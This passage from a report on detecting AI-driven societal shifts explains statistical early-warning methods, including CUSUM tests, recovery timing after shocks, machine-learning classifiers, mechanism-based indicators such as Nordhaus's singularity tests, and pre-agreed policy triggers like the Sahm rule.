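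When the driver changes faster, recovery may still slow, but by less, and a smaller change takes more data to detect. In the previous section's job-market model, the fast scenario left an analyst less than five years before disturbances stopped fading. Detecting an increase in recovery time from six weeks to twelve would take 21 years of monthly data, according to the sample-size calculation.

Measuring something that recovers faster would ease both problems. After a shock to the job market, for example, the time it takes to fill a vacancy may return to normal sooner than total employment does. The analyst would then have to show that slower recovery in this measure precedes lasting changes in employment.

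### When people react to a warning

Unlike lakes, employers, students and governments can read reports about themselves and change their behaviour in response. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something.

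Suppose an analyst uses past data to set an alarm threshold for the hiring of young workers, and the government promises a wage subsidy whenever the alarm goes off. Employers who expect the subsidy may delay hiring until it arrives. Hiring then dips more often, which sets off the alarm more often, even if AI's effect on the job market hasn't changed. This is the problem Lucas described. The analyst can no longer use the old data to estimate how often the alarm will be false, and can't simply pool data from before and after the policy.

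Goodhart's problem arises when people gain from changing the measure itself. The payroll studies identify occupations by job title, so if employers were paid to keep young people in AI-exposed occupations, some would give existing junior staff new titles. The measured gap would close, but no more young people would be learning the work. A composite of several measures is harder to manipulate, though employers would still concentrate on whichever measure was easiest to change.

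A warning can also help cause what it predicts. Han and colleagues cite research showing that AI is already shifting students' interest in computer science. If a warning leads students to avoid programming, the number of young programmers will fall a few years later, whether or not employers still want them. That may be sensible if the jobs are disappearing, but if they aren't, the warning will have caused a shortage of programmers, and the employment figures will still appear to confirm the warning.

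In other cases, the predicted shift doesn't occur because people acted on the warning. When Pace and colleagues stopped adding nutrients to their lake after an alarm, no large bloom followed. Someone who saw only the alarm and the outcome would count the alarm as a false positive. In the 1,000-lake example, 14% of alarms were true. If precautions prevented half of the collapses, only 7% of alarms would be followed by one, and if they prevented all of them, none would. An agency that judged its warning system by these figures might abandon a system that was helping to prevent collapses.

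A warning has worked if people respond by moving the driver away from the threshold or strengthening whatever helps the system recover. It has failed if they change only the measure, or if their reaction pushes the system closer to the threshold. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the warning series alone, because the signal may fade in all of them. People's reactions can also keep a signal flat while the danger grows, as the forest model showed.

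An agency could prepare for this by stating in advance who will act on an alarm, what they will do and which other measurements should change as a result. For a subsidy to hire beginners, it might check whether those hired are still in the occupation three years later and have moved on to skilled work, without tying payments to those figures. It would also need a comparison with places where no one acted, as Pace and colleagues had with a lake to which they kept adding nutrients. A government could create this comparison by introducing the subsidy in some regions a year or two before others, as long as employers didn't simply move their hiring between regions.

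## Other ways to detect a shift caused by AI

An analyst would need about 21 years of monthly data to detect a doubling in recovery time. A lasting change in the average of a series is much easier to detect, often within a year, but only after it has happened. Several other methods are meant to give warning before a shift without relying on a trend in small fluctuations.

### Testing for a change in the average

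The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a form of change-point detection that factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Take a monthly series that normally fluctuates around a constant level, and express each reading z as a number of standard deviations above or below that level. The test keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and gives an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A parallel total, with −zₜ in place of zₜ, detects falls. The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero as long as nothing has changed. With the usual settings, k is 0.5 and h is 5. If five successive readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 2.0, for example, the total goes 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.7, a little over halfway to an alarm.

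If the average rises by one standard deviation, S gains 0.5 a month on average and passes 5 after about 10 months. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every 465 monthly readings, or 39 years. A shift of two standard deviations takes about 4 months to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 38 months.

The analyst has to know the normal level, but an estimate from 24 independent readings is only accurate to within about 0.2 standard deviations. If the estimate is off by 0.25 standard deviations, false alarms occur about every 12 years instead of every 39.

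Autocorrelation increases false alarms more. Any ten consecutive readings that add up to more than 10 set off an alarm, because the allowance subtracts only 5 from their sum. If the readings are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2 and about a 0.08% chance of exceeding 10. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 5.1 and the chance to 2.5%, about 32 times as high. By a rough calculation, false alarms then come every three or four years.

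To avoid these false alarms, the analyst can predict each reading from the previous one and apply the test to the prediction errors. But after a lasting shift, the predictions soon adjust to the new level, so the errors show only half of the shift when the autocorrelation is 0.5. A shift of one standard deviation then takes more than two years to detect.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, looked back at the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Its analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The data ran to December 2025, 20 months after the speed-up began.

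Applying CUSUM from the start might have revealed the change sooner. The earlier pace was about 8 points a year, and the score moved away from that trend by about 7 points a year. Assuming monthly readings scattered around the old trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the alarm would come after about 8 months. The alarm would be less reliable in practice because the best score stays the same until a new model beats it, so successive readings are far from independent.

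The break is also in the driver, AI progress, rather than in society. Faster progress increases the risk of rate-induced tipping, but it doesn't show that any job market or institution has changed. To detect such a change, the analyst would have to apply the test to a social series, where a recession or a reworded survey question could also cause a break.

### Timing the recovery from known shocks

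One large shock can reveal more about recovery than decades of small fluctuations. Suppose that a system follows the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process described earlier and the analyst knows its resting level. If a shock pushes it a standard deviations away, following its return gives the recovery rate with a relative error of about 2/a. Ordinary fluctuations over a period T give a relative error of about

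√(2 / (|λ|T))

where |λ| is the recovery rate. A shock of 10 standard deviations therefore gives an error of about 20%. To get the same precision from ordinary fluctuations, the analyst would have to watch for 50 recovery times, or 25 years if recovery takes six months. Two such shocks, one before and one after a doubling of the recovery time, would be just enough to detect the change.

In a job market, the shocks could be factory closures, hurricanes or strikes. An economist could compare how long employment takes to recover in districts where firms use a lot of AI and in similar districts where they use little, then repeat the comparison a few years later.

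A service that relies on AI could create its own shocks. A hospital might switch off its AI scheduling software for an afternoon every few months and time how long staff take to clear the backlog. If the backlog took longer to clear each time, with the same number of patients and staff, the hospital would be losing its ability to manage without the software.

Outside such drills, shocks are hard to compare, because the government may pay for retraining after one factory closes and do nothing after another. Lohmann dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of volcanic eruptions, and economists would need to average over many local shocks. The simple formula also fails for very large shocks. A drill run close to a threshold could itself cause a collapse.

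Recovery tests avoid the problem of inferring resilience from noise, but the theory's other limits still apply, such as slowing without a threshold.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Machine-learning programs can find subtler patterns than a rise in variance, but they need thousands of labelled examples, far more than the known collapses provide. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) simulated these examples in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*. They generated random systems of two equations, kept those that settled to a resting state, and searched each for a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation. Then they added noise and moved a parameter steadily towards the bifurcation. Noise often tipped a simulation early, so they used change-point detection to find the jump and kept only the readings before it. For comparison, they ran other simulations with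 every parameter fixed.

The training sets held 500,000 series of 500 readings and 200,000 series of 1,500. A neural network learned from these to sort a series into four classes, one for each of the three bifurcations and one for no bifurcation. On simulated series held back from training, its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, was 84% for the shorter series and 88% for the longer ones.

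Bury and colleagues then tested it on systems outside its training set: three models, and real data on ancient climates, oxygen loss in the Mediterranean and a heated tube that starts to hum. It clearly did better than variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. On the ancient climate data, it was about as good as autocorrelation. For one variable of a disease model, all three methods were little better than guessing.

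This is a strong result for systems approaching a bifurcation. But Bury and colleagues chose the real data because earlier studies had reported slowing down in them. They also didn't test how accuracy falls as records get shorter. The shortest training series had 50 readings, and a monthly series that began with ChatGPT's release has about that many in late 2026.

A classifier can badly misclassify a kind of transition that was missing from its training data. *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection* (Grohganz, Bury and colleagues, 2026) trained one on only two classes, folds and stable systems. When tested on 100 simulated series that led to a transcritical bifurcation, which is usually gradual and reversible, the classifier labelled 76% of them as folds. Adding a check for unfamiliar data cut this error to about a third, but at the chosen setting the check also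 rejected about a third of the real folds.

The result also depended on the length of the record. For a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, the version for long records gave a 99% probability of a fold in the carbon data, but the version for short records gave an 87% probability that no fold was coming when applied to the last 500 readings of the same data.

Other researchers have trained networks on shifts that are not bifurcations. *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (Huang, Bathiany and colleagues, 2024) used the moving-valley equation from Ritchie and Sieber's study, with the driver changing slightly too slowly to cause tipping without noise. With noise, about 37% of the simulations tipped. Variance and autocorrelation couldn't predict which ones would tip, but the networks could, with an accuracy of about 60% at 100 time steps ahead and 95% at 10. In that system,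 100 steps is only twice the ordinary recovery time, so the reliable predictions came very late.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each lead time, which assumes that the analyst knows when tipping would occur. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tries to remove this assumption and to handle several kinds of tipping together. In two of the three systems that Huang and colleagues studied, the networks had little trouble with driver speeds that were absent from training. In the third, which oscillates, accuracy was high mainly for speeds close to the one used in training, until they added examples from the other two systems to the training data.

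Results from spatial data are similar. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained neural networks on a simulated grid of tiny magnets that can suddenly align. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for a model of spreading desert and 0.97 for one of sea ice. For abrupt shifts in detailed climate models, it ranged from 0.90 to below 0.50, which is worse than chance. Many of those shifts may not have involved any loss of stability.

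The newest approach gives the network a few complete records from similar systems along with the one it has to classify. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on about a million tasks from 120,000 random systems. They report that it did better than older classifiers across 14 systems, including some with rate-induced tipping, which was absent from its training data. If others confirm this, classifiers may depend less on their training data than the earlier results suggest.

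Nobody has a complete record of a shift similar to AI's effects on society to use as a training example, or a simulation of society good enough to generate realistic training data. A network trained on two-equation systems would still return a probability for a series of hiring data, but an analyst couldn't tell whether to trust it. When O'Brien and colleagues applied an unadjusted classifier to lake data, the results depended mostly on how they had scaled the readings.

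### Indicators based on a mechanism

If researchers know roughly what keeps a system stable, they can measure that directly and need far less data. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, specify which processes affect a system without specifying their exact form. For a population, births add individuals and deaths remove them. Lade and Gross assume that each individual's risk of death doesn't depend on population size, which gives

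λ = (change in births / change in population) − (deaths / population)

The population is stable while λ is negative. In a simulation, 15 readings of population and births were enough to show λ rising towards zero well before the collapse. In a simulated fishery, λ rose before the collapse, though possibly too early to be useful, while variance calculated from the same yearly data rose only during or after it.

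The same reasoning could apply to employment, with hires in place of births and departures in place of deaths. Suppose that 3% of workers leave their jobs each month, and each job lost reduces monthly hiring by 0.01 jobs because of lost spending. Then λ is 0.01 − 0.03, or −0.02, and recovery takes 50 months. If AI weakened demand for workers so that each lost job reduced hiring by 0.02, recovery would take 100 months. At 0.03, lost jobs would no longer come back. However, a recession lowers hiring and employment together, which would make the feedback look stronger than it is. Lade and Gross avoided such problems because they knew which processes mattered in their simulations.

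In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for a much larger change, in which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate without limit. The mechanism requires that computing can replace other inputs, such as human labour, easily enough. If it can, businesses will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. Otherwise, the share will shrink, because the inputs that remain scarce will absorb most of the spending.

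A standard production model shows how slowly this indicator could move. Let s be the share of spending that goes to computing, g the yearly rate at which computing gets cheaper relative to other inputs, and e the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Then

growth rate of s/(1 − s) = (e − 1) · g

If g is 20% and e is 1.25, s/(1 − s) grows by 5% a year, and the share takes about 59 years to rise from 5% to 50%. If e is below 1, the share falls no matter how cheap computing becomes.

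Nordhaus looked at several such signs, including whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital was taking a larger share of income. Some moved in the predicted direction, but he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so the tests need to be repeated with recent figures. Extrapolation is also risky, because AI could raise e by learning tasks that only people could do before. An advantage of these tests over most early-warning signals is that they can provide evidence against the mechanism, for example if the share of spending on computing stayed flat for years while prices fell.

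The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* instead assesses how well a country could withstand a shock. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) sort its indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity is the longer-term effort to prepare. For cyberattacks, the suggested measures include how quickly organisations install security updates and how many cybersecurity specialists a country trains.

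Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia for two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They identified some gaps, including in stockpiles for health emergencies. But they didn't calculate an overall score, and without an agreed standard they couldn't judge whether Australia was resilient enough. Many of their sources only ranked countries against one another, so a country could rise in the ranking because others had got worse.

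The framework doesn't depend on a theory of tipping. It describes a country at one point in time, so it can't show that a shift is approaching, but repeating it every year would reveal declines. Recovery tests could then show whether it measures the right things. If countries with high coping scores don't restore services faster than others after a cyberattack, the indicators need replacing.

### Lead time and dependence on theory

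The methods that depend least on theory tend to give the least notice.

| Method | When it could give notice | Data needed | False alarms | Dependence on theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | About 10 months after a shift of one standard deviation | A stable period to set the normal level, then monthly readings | About every 39 years if readings are independent, every 3 or 4 if autocorrelation is 0.5 | Low |
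| Recovery tests | Before a shift, if stability declines slowly | Repeated shocks of similar size | Likely if shocks or government responses differ | Moderate |
| Trained classifiers | Before a shift that resembles the training data | At least 50 readings, and many simulations | Unknown for a new kind of shift | High, through the simulations |
| Lade and Gross's indicator | Before a shift | About 15 readings of each process in a simple case | Unknown outside simulations | High |
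| Nordhaus's tests | Possibly decades before | Long national accounts | Unknown, since no singularity has occurred | High |
| Capacity framework | No timing | One set of national statistics | No alarm to be false | Low |

For shifts caused by AI, CUSUM is the easiest method to start with, because its error rates are known and it works on any series with a stable past. Recovery tests are the most likely to give earlier warning, since hospitals, banks and public offices can run drills without waiting decades for data. A classifier adds little until researchers can show that it works on social data with known outcomes.

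### Triggers agreed in advance

These indicators are useful only if they lead someone to act. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that a warning system needs a decision-maker who can respond, and that its quality can't be measured unless each forecast covers a fixed period. An agreed trigger meets both conditions by specifying which indicator counts, what level it must reach, by when, and what will then happen.

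In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. She wanted to avoid the months that politicians usually spend arguing about whether a recession has begun. A similar trigger for AI might fund entry-level jobs once the employment gap between young workers more exposed to AI and those less exposed had widened by a set amount for six months.

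Agreeing on a response in advance can save a lot of time. Suppose a test takes 10 months to detect a shift, legislators take a year to agree on a response, and an agency takes six months to set it up. Help then arrives after 28 months. If the legislators agree on the response and the agency prepares it beforehand, help can arrive soon after the alarm. A fixed threshold also prevents officials who dislike the response from raising the threshold when the indicator gets close to it, and it leaves a record of correct and false alarms that others can check.

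The main objection is that nobody knows where to put the threshold. Sahm's rule was based on many past recessions, and it still gave an apparent false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment crossed the threshold but the economy kept growing. There are no past cases from which to set a threshold for a shift caused by AI. Disagreement about the threshold may also weaken the agreement itself. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less to avoid a danger when they are unsure where the threshold lies. And a response chosen in advance may be wrong for what happens. For example, wage subsidies for beginners would do little if employers had stopped hiring because of a recession.

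AI developers already use a different kind of trigger. Gandhi and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. These thresholds apply to what a model can do, so a company's models could stay below all of them while its products changed a job market.

A government can reduce the harm from a badly chosen threshold by setting more than one, with stronger responses tied to higher thresholds. With CUSUM, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 months to 8, but false alarms come every 14 years on average instead of every 39, if readings are independent. The lower threshold could trigger an inexpensive response, such as surveying employers to find out why hiring has changed, and the higher one could trigger the subsidy. The government could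 also give the subsidy an end date, so that continuing it would require new evidence that the shift had lasted.
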